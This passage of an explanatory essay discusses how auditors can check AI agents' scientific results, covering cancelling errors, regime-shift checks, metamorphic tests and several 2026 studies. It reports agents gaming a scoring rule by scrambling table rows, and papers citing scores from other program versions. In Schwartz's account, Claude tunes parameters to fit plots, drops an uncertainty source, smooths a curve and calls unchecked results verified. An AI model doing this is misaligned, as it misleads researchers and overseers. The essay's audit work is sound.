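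The 18 mismatches in the first column have very different causes. Four came from AI Scientist-v2 papers that reported the score of a different version of the program. One paper gave 25.39, the score from a side experiment, for a program that scored 22.79. This resembles the consistent errors in Dong's study, since the number came from the system's own records. Some AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because helper files were missing from the submission, which doesn't show that their original scores were false. The same system had an altered copy of one scoring program. Rerunning everything with that copy would have confirmed the score, and only the official version revealed the difference.

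A confirmed score can still be worthless. In one AI-Researcher paper, the program raised its score by rearranging the values within each row of a database table, which ruined the table because the values no longer belonged to their columns. The second part of the audit caught this. A DeepScientist program did the same thing, but only two of five model judges flagged it, and it passed.

ScientistOne did best in every column, tying with others in two, but Meng and colleagues built both it and the audit. They checked every flag from the first three parts by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't reveal what the audit missed. They also warn that much of AI Scientist-v2's poor performance on task rules and method descriptions arises because its design doesn't suit these problems.

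ScientistOne's only failure was a paper that described a fixed routing rule in the code as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver." In *Science One Framework*, Google's public summary of the work, Meng and Pfister (2026) use the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems got wrong.

### Which check sees which fault

The first two rows of the table below are based on measurements from Dong's study. The other rows are inferred from how the checks work, with at most a few observed cases each. A "yes" assumes that the fault is larger than the tolerance and that the second calculation doesn't repeat it.

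| Fault | Provenance check | Re-execution | Recomputation | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report contradicts the log or results file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reading the files side by side |
| The same wrong number is in every file | No | Yes | Yes | Working out a small result by hand |
| The score belongs to another version of the program | Only if it checks which version ran | Yes | Yes, if the auditor scores the submitted version | Reading the run records |
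| The code has a bug | No | No | Yes | Reading the code |
| The calculation uses a poor input, such as the tungsten pseudopotential | No | No | Yes, if the auditor chooses the input independently | Comparing with experiment |
| The data contain an error | No | No | No, if the auditor uses the same data | Testing the data against their documentation |
| The program exploits the scoring rule | No | No | Only with a different measure of success | Reading the code against the task rules |
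| The number is right but the explanation is wrong, as with Eulig's relative windows | No | No | Only if the observable measures what the explanation claims | A regime-shift check |
| The paper describes a method that the code doesn't use | No | No | Not reliably | Reading the paper beside the code |
| An image is duplicated or a reference doesn't exist | No | No | No | Comparing images, searching databases |

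## What a matching number can hide

An analysis turns many inputs and choices into one number, and many combinations of them give the same number. Comparing results therefore can't detect an error that leaves the number unchanged or changes it by less than the tolerance. Two errors may cancel each other, or an error may affect the explanation, the question or the data instead of the arithmetic.

### Two errors that cancel

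Suppose an agent measures how quickly a radioactive sample decays, using

rate = (N − B)/(εL)

where N is the number of clicks from a detector, B is the number that background radiation caused, ε is the share of decays that the detector registers, and L is the length of the measurement in hours. With N = 1000, B = 100, ε = 0.5 and L = 10, the rate is 900/5, or 180 decays per hour. If the agent wrongly uses B = 190 and ε = 0.45, the rate is 810/4.5, which is also 180. An auditor who recomputes the rate from the right inputs will see a perfect match.

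Many other wrong pairs would pass too. Any B and ε that satisfy B = 1000 − 1800ε give exactly 180, and pairs close to that line also pass if the check allows a tolerance.

Correcting only one of the two errors makes the result worse. Fixing only the background gives a rate of 200, and fixing only the efficiency gives 162. Someone who trusts the 180 may take either result as a sign that the correction was a mistake.

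Two unrelated errors would rarely cancel this well by chance, but they can if someone adjusts the analysis towards an expected answer, for example by lowering the efficiency until 162 becomes 180. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations built with language models, describes a similar adjustment. A factor that controls how fast material builds up on a surface was about 53 times too small, and it was raised until the build-up looked plausible, without being calibrated against an experiment. A factor chosen this way can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

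The auditor can expose the errors in the decay rate by comparing B and ε as well as the final result. Each extra quantity rules out more of the wrong combinations. But comparing values at a few points may not be enough. In one case from *Solver to System* (2026), Gemini 3.7 judged a wave simulation program valid because its saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance, even though the program contained a spurious force that violated conservation laws.

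### The conductivity of iron

*From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026) describes a real calculation in which errors cancelled. In a magnetic metal such as iron, an electric current drifts sideways even without an external magnetic field. The *anomalous Hall conductivity* measures the strength of this effect in siemens per centimetre (S/cm). Claude Opus 4.6 calculated it in three separate runs, and the third gave −771.5 S/cm, which differs by only 2.7 per cent from a published calculated value of about −751 S/cm.

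One step of the calculation replaces the full set of electron states with a smaller model, which reproduces exactly only the states inside an energy range called the *frozen window*. The conductivity depends on states near the Fermi energy, roughly the highest energy that electrons fill, which is about 17.5 electronvolts (eV) here. The window should therefore extend well above 17.5 eV. The agent tried four upper limits:

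| Upper limit of the window (eV) | Conductivity (S/cm) | Difference from −751 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | −921 | 23% |
| 17.5 | −668 | 11% |
| 18.5 | −628 | 16% |
| 20 | −626 | 17% |

The last two results are almost equal, which suggests raising the limit further would change little. The result at 17 eV is far from them, so it has not converged. But the agent kept 17 eV and refined the mesh of points over which the program adds up the conductivity. This moved the result from −921 to −771.5, close to the published value. The agent recorded advice to keep the limit low. Huang attributes the agreement to the two effects cancelling out.

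The size of the remaining error is unclear because none of the seven calculations in the series combined a high limit with the refined mesh. If refining the mesh shifted the result at 20 eV by the same 150 S/cm, the conductivity would be about −476 S/cm, 37 per cent away from the published value, but the shift could well be smaller.

Huang then asked the same model to review the advice in separate sessions, and added instructions to the prompt to address the different ways the reviews failed. The reviewer had to quote its sources word for word, so that it couldn't rely on memory and claim to have checked them. It also had to test a finding's conclusion separately from its data, search for the specific recommendation, and download the original input files of official tutorials. One reviewer did all this and found that the tutorial for iron sets the limit at 30 eV, but it explained the difference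 away as a peculiarity of the tutorial's pseudopotential and approved the advice with caveats. Huang then added an instruction that a finding is either completely correct or not, and later reviewers rejected the advice.

This shows that a model can find a cancellation when given enough direction. Because Huang designed the review around this particular mistake, it doesn't measure how often a model would find one that nobody knew about. A ban on qualified verdicts could also lead reviewers to reject findings that need only a small correction.

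Agents kept following the advice after it was rejected. In six later runs on iron, every agent chose 17 eV, although the corrected advice was in their shared database. One noticed that the tutorial used 30 eV but preferred 17 eV because of the earlier result of −771.5. An agent working on nickel had no earlier nickel result to copy. It started with a limit of 20 eV and came within 1 per cent of the published value, but Huang warns that cancelling errors may also partly explain this match, since nobody checked whether the settings had converged.

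An auditor who compares −771.5 with the published −751 at a tolerance of 5 per cent would pass the iron calculation. Recomputing it with a limit of 20 eV and the original mesh would give −626 and reveal the problem. But −626 is further from the published value than the agent's result is, so the auditor would need the results in the table to defend it.

### A right answer on the wrong basis

An agent can also give a right answer and a wrong explanation for it, as in the Cherenkov study. Even when it gives no explanation, it usually implies that it found the answer in the data.

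In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this with 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made versions of each data file that kept, removed or reversed the evidence for the right answer. To confirm that each edit had worked, they recomputed a reference statistic chosen in advance, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a given gene. They then ran the same agents on every version.

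Agents built on Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. In just 41 per cent of cases, an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from its file but still answered PECAM1 because it had ruled out the other options, and it received full marks on the benchmark.

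Recomputing the reference statistic on the original files would confirm all the correct answers, because those data support them. Zhang and Li argue that no score based on a single run can show where an answer came from. Two agents could take the same steps and give the same answers on the original file, yet respond differently if someone reversed the evidence.

Multiple-choice questions about familiar genes are unusually easy to answer without data. An agent could hardly guess a three-digit average from a file it has never seen, so the 41 per cent is weak evidence about numerical results. Recomputation also helped Zhang and Li find faulty questions. Of the 22 that a reference statistic could decide, they excluded four because the data didn't support the official answers.

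### The right answer to a different question

A calculation can be correct at every step and still solve a different problem from the one the user posed. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors in files that language models wrote for MOOSE, an open-source simulation program. Each block in a MOOSE file adds a known term to the equations, so Song and colleagues could reconstruct the equations from the file, compare them with an expert's version, and score the agreement from 0 to 1.

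Three models attempted 220 tasks and could repair their files using only the program's error messages. Between 39 and 40 per cent of the files then ran but scored below 0.85. When the models instead received a list of mismatched equations, the share fell to between 28 and 31 per cent. The standard for running was loose, because a file could meet it by showing no error within two seconds.

A common repair can change what a file calculates. If a block refers to something undefined, the model may delete the block to clear the error. If that block contained the rate of change over time, the file now runs but calculates the final steady state instead of the change over time.

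Whether an auditor notices an error can depend on which value they check. Suppose a metal bar 10 centimetres long starts at 0 degrees, and one end is then held at 100 degrees while the other stays at 0. If heat spreads through the bar roughly as in copper, with a diffusivity of 1 square centimetre per second, the middle is at about 26 degrees after 10 seconds and 49.8 degrees after a minute. A steady-state calculation gives 50 degrees at both times. An auditor who checks only the temperature after a minute, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, would pass that calculation.

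Song and colleagues also ran 30 pairs of simulations in which one version contained a planted error. All of the simulations converged, so checking that they ran successfully caught none of the errors. Their score detected missing terms and wrong boundary conditions, but it stayed close to 1 for some files with wrong coefficients, even when the results were noticeably off. Recomputation can catch a wrong coefficient because the resulting number changes, so it complements the score.

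An agent can also make the mistake at the end, when it reads off the result. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark for molecular simulations, describes agents that extract the wrong quantity or average over the wrong stretch of time and get plausible but incorrect numbers. According to *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), only reading the script can reveal errors that leave no signal in the output. That is true for someone who has only the output, but an auditor can also catch these errors by writing a second simulation from the user's original request, provided they change the result by more than the tolerance. A simulation written from the agent's summary of the request could repeat the mistake.

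### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues propose a *fidelity audit* for wrong-question errors. They distinguish the claim, the *artefact* that a computer runs to check it, and the resulting *verdict*. A reliable tool guarantees that the verdict is right for the artefact, but not that the artefact expresses the claim.

Eigner and colleagues start from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which concerns mathematics translated into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In one example they cite from it, the Lean version of an estimate involves m + 5 derivatives where the original text has m + 4. Lean can correctly accept a proof of such an estimate, but the statement proved is different from the original. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful, so some cases need a person to decide.

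The audit has nine steps, four of which do most to separate the auditor from the agent's view of its work:

1. The auditor sees only the agreed wording of the claim, the source and the final files, and none of the agent's reasoning.
2. The auditor works out afresh which file checks which claim, and compares this with the agent's own list.
3. The auditor translates each file back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only".
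4. The auditor changes one item at a time and reruns the check, to see whether that item makes the difference it should.

The fourth step would expose the faulty leap-year count. When the record for 1900 is deleted, a correct count would stay at 49, but the agent's count falls from 50 to 49 because its code treated 1900 as a leap year.

The auditor then gives each claim one of five verdicts: the artefact is faithful, it proves the claim by a different argument, it establishes a different statement, it is a faithful attempt at a proof that failed, or the auditor can't decide. If several apply, the verdict of a different statement takes priority, because readers would mistake that statement for an answer to the original question.

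Eigner and colleagues tested the audit's supporting tools on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so an ordinary comparison to two decimal places would pass the claim. Their system separated two readings of it. It refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that the maximum rounds to 0.37, but only the person who made the claim can say which they meant.

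The fidelity audit itself was not run on this example, and nobody has measured how often it finds a real mismatch. In the current version, the same AI system writes the artefacts, translates them back and performs the audit, so one misreading could pass through all three steps.

### Faults that were already in the data

Two correct calculations can give the same wrong result if the file they use is wrong. Suppose the detector in the first example recorded 1,100 clicks, and a filter meant to remove electrical noise deleted 100 genuine ones. The agent and the auditor both receive a file with 1,000 clicks and calculate 180 decays per hour. They would have calculated 200 from the original recording.

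The count of 1,000 does not show that this happened, because a weaker sample and a working filter would have given the same count. *AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components* (Zhan, Yu and Jia, 2026) describes the general problem. Many datasets are produced by earlier calibration, filtering and reconstruction. These steps can turn different physical states into the same data, and no later analysis can then tell those states apart. An auditor cannot always return to the raw measurements, which may be private, too large to share or in a proprietary format.

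When the raw measurements exist and the agent has cleaned them, the auditor has to choose which version to recompute from. Starting from the cleaned file repeats every mistake in the cleaning. Starting from the raw file tests the cleaning too, but makes a mismatch harder to interpret, since two people can defensibly clean the same file in different ways. Zhan and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of cleaning method as part of the analysis and carry the resulting uncertainty into their conclusions, instead of reporting one version as if it were the only one.

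### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A mismatch can refute an explanation if the reference and the comparison are sound, but a match can't confirm one. Eulig calls the check one-sided for this reason.

How much a match is worth depends on how often a wrong explanation would also produce it. Suppose an auditor gives an explanation an even chance of being right before the check, and a right explanation would produce a match 95 per cent of the time:

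| Chance that a wrong explanation also matches | Explanation right, after a match | Explanation right, after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

The match provides almost no evidence in the first row and strong evidence in the last, although even there it can't exclude an explanation that nobody has thought of. An auditor who wants to test an explanation should therefore pick a quantity for which the plausible alternatives predict different values. For example, the auditor can tell the two simulations apart by the temperature of the bar after 10 seconds, but not after a minute.

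### Whether matching outcomes are enough

Eulig sets out the case for judging an analysis only by its results, which is that checking an explanation takes a lot of work and is unnecessary for many uses. If a system will work under the same conditions it was tested in, good test results are a good guide to later results. The case against is that scientific claims usually extend to untested conditions, where there are no results to compare.

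The decay measurement lets both sides make their case. The table compares the correct analysis with the one that uses B = 190 and ε = 0.45, for samples of different strengths in the same detector over 10 hours:

| Clicks | Correct rate | Rate with both errors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no sample) | 0 | −20 | Impossible result |
| 900 | 160 | 158 | −1.4% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 180 | None |
| 1,100 | 200 | 202 | +1.1% |
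| 10,000 | 1,980 | 2,180 | +10% |

A laboratory whose samples always give between 900 and 1,100 clicks could use the faulty analysis for years and never be wrong by more than 2 per cent. Checking only the final results is enough for that laboratory until it receives a much stronger sample or publishes the efficiency of 0.45 for others to use.

The argument for judging an analysis by its outcomes depends on conditions staying the same, and past successes can't establish that they will. Somebody also has to monitor the conditions, for example by flagging any sample outside the tested range. A change of detector would require a new test even if the number of clicks stayed the same.

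In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains and found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of the recorded traces. They conclude that evaluation based on outcomes cannot detect such failures.

Their own results support a narrower conclusion. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows such as molecular simulation (82 per cent of traces), yet the best agents came close to full marks on the more guided of these tasks. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence less often (60 per cent of traces) but performed worse. In two of those domains, an agent's chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts fell below 5 per cent. Repeated outcome tests revealed unreliable agents where careful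 reasoning mattered, but couldn't show which individual successes came from attempts in which the agent had ignored evidence.

The three models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the steps in the traces, so the percentages may not hold for newer systems or other labellers.

Both sides compare outcomes, since testing an explanation under new conditions requires it. They differ over which conditions someone has to test before accepting a claim. For a routine measurement, testing under the conditions of use is enough. For a general claim, Eulig asks for at least one test outside the original conditions. The last row of the table shows why a test far from those conditions is better than one close to them, because the two errors still almost cancel at 1,100 clicks but no longer do at 10,000.

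## Checks when the correct observable is unknown

An auditor cannot recompute an observable that nobody has identified yet. If Eulig's agents had been the first to ask whether arrival times separate muons from electrons, an auditor would have had no early-photon fraction to compute, and the agents' wrong explanations would still have looked plausible. An auditor checking a discovery therefore has to start from something else that is known, such as what the agent's own explanation predicts under other conditions, how the answer must behave in a special case or when the input changes, the size of a planted signal, or what other analysts found in the same data.

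### The regime-shift check

A *mechanism claim* is an agent's explanation of why its result holds. It usually covers more cases than the data behind it, so it makes predictions that an auditor can test. Eulig turns this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Extract the mechanism. The auditor finds the reason that the report gives for the result.

2. Turn it into a signed prediction, meaning an inequality with a direction, such as "the spread is wider for muons than for electrons". The prediction must concern a neighbouring *regime*, a range of conditions that the agent did not use to support its claim.

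3. Get data in that regime. The agent's files may already contain some. If not, the auditor runs one more simulation.

4. Score the prediction. If it fails, a person reviews the mechanism before anyone relies on it. If it holds, the mechanism has survived one test and may still be wrong.

In episode 19, after rejecting the false suggestion in its prompt that electrons give more early light, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a different observable, σ, the standard deviation of the photon arrival times within an event. It argued that muons have a large σ because their light comes from many positions along a track, which gives them an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It presented this as true at every distance.

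The agent's evidence of a separation came from 20 and 25 metres, which leaves 10 metres for the check. At 10 metres, the agent's table gives a σ of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The muon value is far below 10 nanoseconds, and the two values are nearly equal, although Eulig says the agent's explanation predicts the largest gap at this distance.

But the simplest signed prediction, that σ is larger for muons at 10 metres, is correct (6.73 against 6.52). The episode fails only if the auditor also tests the claimed size, or predicts that the gap is wider at 10 metres than at 20. Step 2 requires only a direction, so an auditor who followed it exactly could have passed the episode. Extracting every number in the mechanism claim as well is safer. The result also depends on which distance the auditor tests. Averaged over all the runs, σ for muons was 7.2 nanoseconds at 10 metres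 and 11.4 at 25, so the claimed size would have passed at 25 metres.

The three Gemini episodes that failed the check also relied on σ, which one of the agents calculated from ten randomly chosen photons per event. The table gives σ in nanoseconds, with muons first:

| Agent | Claim | 10 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prompt B | Electrons have the wider spread | 4.73 / 5.68 | 10.25 / 9.10 | 8.84 / 6.61 |
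| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Prompt B | Muons have the wider spread | 4.27 / 5.98 | 10.24 / 8.35 | 11.89 / 6.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prompt D | Muons have the wider spread | 8.30 / 6.90 | 12.32 / 5.94 | 8.04 / 8.89 |

Given the same prompt, the first two agents explained opposite rules with equally plausible physics. The first rule fails at 20 and 25 metres, and the second fails at 10 metres. Gemini 2.5 Pro also proposed treating events at 10 metres with a σ above 3.79 nanoseconds as muons, although in its own data that cut-off favours electrons. The third agent noticed the reversal at 25 metres, attributed it to more scattering in the ice, and still called σ a robust indicator.

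### Noise in a single run

Each of these numbers comes from a run of only 50 events per particle. When Eulig compared single runs from all the episodes, the order of the two particles reversed in 10 of 25 runs at 10 metres and in 5 of 26 at 25 metres. In the pooled data, there is almost no difference at 10 metres, and the spread for muons is about 2 to 4 nanoseconds wider at 20 and 25 metres.

The three failures are therefore not equally convincing. The pooled data clearly contradict the first agent's rule at 20 and 25 metres. The second agent's rule failed at a distance where the particles are nearly level. Another run might have put muons ahead, but the rule would still be useless there. The third failure is probably due to chance, since the pooled data at 25 metres agree with the agent's prediction. Eulig acknowledges this but still counts the failure because the agent stated a general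 rule that didn't hold in its own run.

The same noise can make a correct explanation fail the check. The early-photon fraction should be higher for muons, but at 25 metres it was higher for electrons in 11 of 26 runs, so an auditor who ran the check once at that distance would have had about a 40 per cent chance of flagging a correct explanation. Even about 500 events per particle were too few to confirm the order, with fractions of 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, a difference of less than one standard error.

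Repeating the run helps if there is a real gap. For example, the correct prediction for σ at 25 metres fails in 19 per cent of single runs, but it fails in at least two out of three runs about 10 per cent of the time. If the data are still compatible with both signs, the auditor should record the check as inconclusive or move to a regime with more photons.

The check also needs a trusted source of data in the new regime. Eulig could set the simulator to another distance, but a team with records from one hospital can't generate records from a second. Asking a language model to judge the explanation is no substitute, because without new data the model has nothing to compare the claim with and may approve a coherent but wrong argument. A simulator can also be unreliable outside the conditions it was tested in, so a failed prediction may result from an error in the simulator.

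Finally, the check works only on claims that extend beyond their evidence. The three agents that used a relative window limited their claims to short distances, so the check had no prediction to test.

### Known limits and conservation laws

When there is no neighbouring regime, Eulig suggests using known boundary conditions or limiting cases. The auditor finds a special case with a known answer, sets the inputs to match it and runs the agent's code. In the radioactive decay example, an empty detector must give a rate of zero. The analysis with two cancelling errors gave −20, so this test alone would have shown that the analysis was wrong, without a reference value for any real sample.

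A conservation law allows a similar check, but the auditor tests whether a quantity stays constant. Suppose an agent simulates a weight on a frictionless spring by advancing its position and velocity in small time steps. If the mass and stiffness are both 1, the simplest method multiplies the total energy by 1 + h² at every step of length h. When h is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01 per cent per step, which is hard to see in a plot of the first few swings. After 10,000 steps, it has grown by a factor of 2.7. An auditor who tracks the energy will find the fault without knowing where the weight should be.

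But if the agent used an accurate method and typed 2 for the stiffness instead of 1, the energy would stay constant while the weight oscillated 41 per cent too fast. Checking a conservation law can reveal that a program solves its equation badly, but it can miss a wrong equation that also obeys the law. The auditor also has to know that the law applies. With friction, the weight should lose energy, so a constant total would indicate an error.

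### Metamorphic relations

An auditor who doesn't know the correct output for any input can still use a metamorphic relation, as with adding 400 to a year in the leap-year example. The auditor runs the agent's code, changes the input in a specified way, runs the code again and compares the two results.

An auditor can take the relation to test from the agent's explanation. Three of the agents believed the relative window measured the leading edge of the flash. If it did, removing one very late photon should hardly change the score. In the made-up electron event, removing that photon changed the score drastically, so an auditor who did not know about f_early(1 ns) could still have found the problem.

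Eulig tested f_early(1 ns) by removing the latest 5 per cent of photons from every event. This cut has a much larger effect on σ than on f_early(1 ns). It reduced the average σ for muons at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. If the photons had been spread evenly over time, σ would have fallen by less than a tenth. Most of the width therefore came from a few late photons and not, as the agents had argued, from the length of the track.

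Another useful change is to shuffle the "muon" and "electron" labels at random. No method should then be able to separate the two groups, so if the agent's program still reports a good separation, the agent has probably tuned and tested it on the same events.

These tests compare the program's outputs only with each other. Adding 5 nanoseconds to every arrival time leaves σ, the relative window and f_early unchanged, so all three pass, whichever is the correct observable. A program that always returns 0.5 passes every test in which the output should stay the same. The auditor therefore also needs tests in which the output should change by a known amount.

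### Planted signals and simulated truth

As with a manufactured solution, a tester can plant an effect of known size, either in real data or in a dataset generated from a known truth, and see whether the analysis recovers it. Planting several sizes, including zero, can reveal different kinds of error. For effects of 0, 1 and 2, a program that returns 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 adds a spurious 0.3 to each result, while one that returns 0, 0.8 and 1.6 loses a fifth of the effect.

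Physicists who search for gravitational waves have used this method on whole research teams. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave from two merging objects would. The analysts found the signal, and the collaborations had a paper ready when they learned in March 2011 that it was a *blind injection*. Because almost nobody knew, the exercise tested people's judgement as well as their software. An auditor can similarly plant an effect in some of ten files and give them all to an agent without saying which contain it.

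A planted signal has the shape the tester expected, so a program may recover it every time and still miss a real signal that has a different shape. Simulated data also contain only the faults somebody thought to simulate, so success on them is weak evidence that the program can handle a broken sensor or a mislabelled file.

Analysts may disagree even when the dataset is simulated. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports on a challenge in which research groups analysed simulated brain scans. The groups had fewer choices to make than in a real study, but different choices still led to different results. With simulated scans, though, the organisers know what they put in and can see which methods recover it.

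### Several independent analyses

If nobody knows the answer, an auditor can give the same data and question to several analysts and see how much their results differ. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did this in 2020 with brain scans of 108 people who had performed a decision-making task. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how 70 teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions.

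According to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 84 per cent of the teams answered yes to one of the nine questions and 6 per cent answered yes to some others, but on five questions between about 20 and 40 per cent did. On two questions, 23 of the 70 teams answered yes, so two teams picked at random would disagree 45 per cent of the time. On such a question, a mismatch between an agent and one other analyst is little evidence of a mistake.

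*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) summarises three studies showing that analysts also disagree in fields other than brain imaging. In one, 29 teams with the same football data disagreed about the size and statistical significance of an effect. In another, 73 teams testing a hypothesis about social policy disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In the third, which involved 164 finance teams, the differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

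AI agents make it easy to collect many analyses, but the agents disagree too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about the market for a large American share fund. A few choices of method explained most of the spread in results, and in some cases a single choice explained nearly all of it. An auditor should therefore group the results by method before averaging them. If 100 agents use one definition and get 2, while 50 use another and get 5, the average of 3 is not the result under either definition. Grouping the results shows that they depend on the definition, which a specialist can then examine.

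Other studies varied the agents. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) used four models, two from Anthropic and two from Qwen, and let each agent choose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites work by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts disagreed about as much as human ones, and 86 per cent of their reports passed an independent AI review. A reviewer who checks only whether an analysis is sound can therefore approve reports with different conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents prompted with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The amount of disagreement depends partly on the prompts, so giving every agent the same belief could produce a misleading consensus.

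Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In the Cherenkov study, a majority vote of the five Opus agents given only the research question would have selected the wrong explanation.

### Supervising a new calculation

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used several of these checks on a calculation with no published answer. In a March 2026 account on Anthropic's website, he describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 for two weeks in December 2025. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. The predicted distribution of this number has a kink where the usual approximations break down, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He gave only written instructions and never edited a file. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

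After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft whose plots showed theory and simulation in excellent agreement. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. For a later plot, he asked for an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the altered one, so a reader could not have spotted the problem by looking at the altered plot.

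Claude's reports of its own checks were also unreliable. It described results as verified when it hadn't checked them. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler, established calculation, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper.

The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He needed hours to confirm the mistake, but Claude corrected it once he said which part to derive again.

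Claude also did not know which checks to run, so Schwartz named the standard ones. One checks that the new result reduces to the established calculation in a known limit. Another, which works like a metamorphic relation, changes an arbitrary energy scale in the equations. The physical prediction should stay the same, apart from small terms that the approximation neglects. Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code and took Claude about five minutes.

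A limit check can also miss a wrong formula. Claude's program multiplied an approximate result, A, by a correction factor, S. The answer has to reduce to A when S is 1, and it did. But A × S² and A × √S also reduce to A, so the test couldn't distinguish the right formula from many wrong ones. Claude had replaced the formula in the paper with a simpler one, which took hours of debugging to discover.

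Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check detailed versions of the calculations too. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Schwartz treated agreement among the three models as a good sign, but found a few places where all three had missed terms. None seemed able to correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result.

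Schwartz's account shows that an expert can find serious errors without a published answer. But it is one supervisor's account of one project with a 2025 model, and it gives no count of the errors each check found. Schwartz also knew which limits and symmetries to test because the underlying theory is mature, and a researcher in a newer field would have fewer to choose from.

### A repeated measurement and a first one

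*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison between work with a reference value and work without one. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 planned and ran several analyses of archived collider data and wrote the reports. Other agents reviewed each stage, and a person had to approve the work before the agents could see the full result. The team examined two of the analyses closely.

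The first repeated an established measurement of how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, using public data from the CMS experiment at CERN. The result is the measured rate divided by the rate that standard theory predicts. The agents got 1.20 ± 1.13, and CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41 for the same type of event.

The two values are only 0.16 standard deviations apart, but the uncertainty is so large that any result between about −1.4 and 3.4 would have been within two standard deviations. The agents' first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20 because it relied on an arbitrary assumption about one background. That value also matches the published one, so the comparison could not have revealed the problem. The agents then replaced the assumption with a direct measurement they had already made but not used. This method was better, but they switched to it after seeing the result,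 and their prompt had named the CMS papers, so the close final match is weak evidence.

Two other checks tested the fit itself. A separate fitting program reproduced it almost exactly, which makes a software bug unlikely but does not check any of the inputs. The agents had also written their own test of how well the model described the data, but it returned p ≈ 0.99 for every fit. The standard test gave p = 0.065, a narrow pass. Running the agents' test on a deliberately bad model would have shown that it was faulty.

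A published value is a much stricter test when the uncertainties are smaller. In another analysis, the agents measured the width of the Z boson, which is related to how quickly it decays, as 2.451 ± 0.012 GeV. The published value from the same experiment is 2.495 ± 0.004 GeV, a difference of 3.4 standard deviations. In their report, the agents attribute the difference to an imperfect correction for events lost in the selection.

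The second closely examined analysis had no published value to match. It measured the *Lund jet plane*, a map of how a quark radiates as it turns into a jet of particles, with each emission placed by its angle and sideways momentum. Earlier measurements all came from proton collisions, where the jets differ too much for a direct comparison. The agents used electron–positron collisions recorded by the ALEPH detector at CERN in 1994, and found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 emissions in each half of an event. They checked this average mainly by varying how they corrected for the detector's imperfections:

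| Check | Change or remaining error in the average |
|---|---|
| Correct half of the simulated events using the other half, then compare with the simulated truth | About 0.4% |
| Use a simpler correction method | 0.10% |
| Use a third correction method | 0.19% |
| Start the correction from newer simulations of the collisions | At most 0.02% |
| Rebuild the whole correction to match those simulations | At most 0.67% |
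| Use data from 1992, 1993 and 1995 | At most 0.11% |

The first row is a test against simulated truth, although the 0.4 per cent is an average over the whole map. The agents added this figure to their uncertainty. The next two rows are repeated analyses by different methods. The agents also checked the map against known limits. The part ruled out by the laws of motion was empty, and the density followed the theoretical formula where that formula should apply.

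These changes are all much smaller than the stated uncertainty of 4.7 per cent, because they don't test its largest sources. Only one simulated sample includes the full ALEPH detector, and every row of the table depends on it. If that simulation loses too many particles or too few, all the results will shift together. The usual test is to repeat the correction with a second detector simulation, but none was available, so the agents estimated this part of the uncertainty indirectly.

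This matters for the most interesting finding, that the measured density is 9 to 18 per cent higher than every modern simulation predicts. The agents' paper calls the excess a genuine feature of the data. The checks make it unlikely that the choice of correction method produced the excess, but they can't rule out a fault in the shared detector simulation. The reviewing agents had already stopped an earlier draft from claiming that the data excluded the simulations "at high significance", a claim that rested on an oversimplified treatment of related uncertainties. Moreno and colleagues present the result as a candidate for others to verify.

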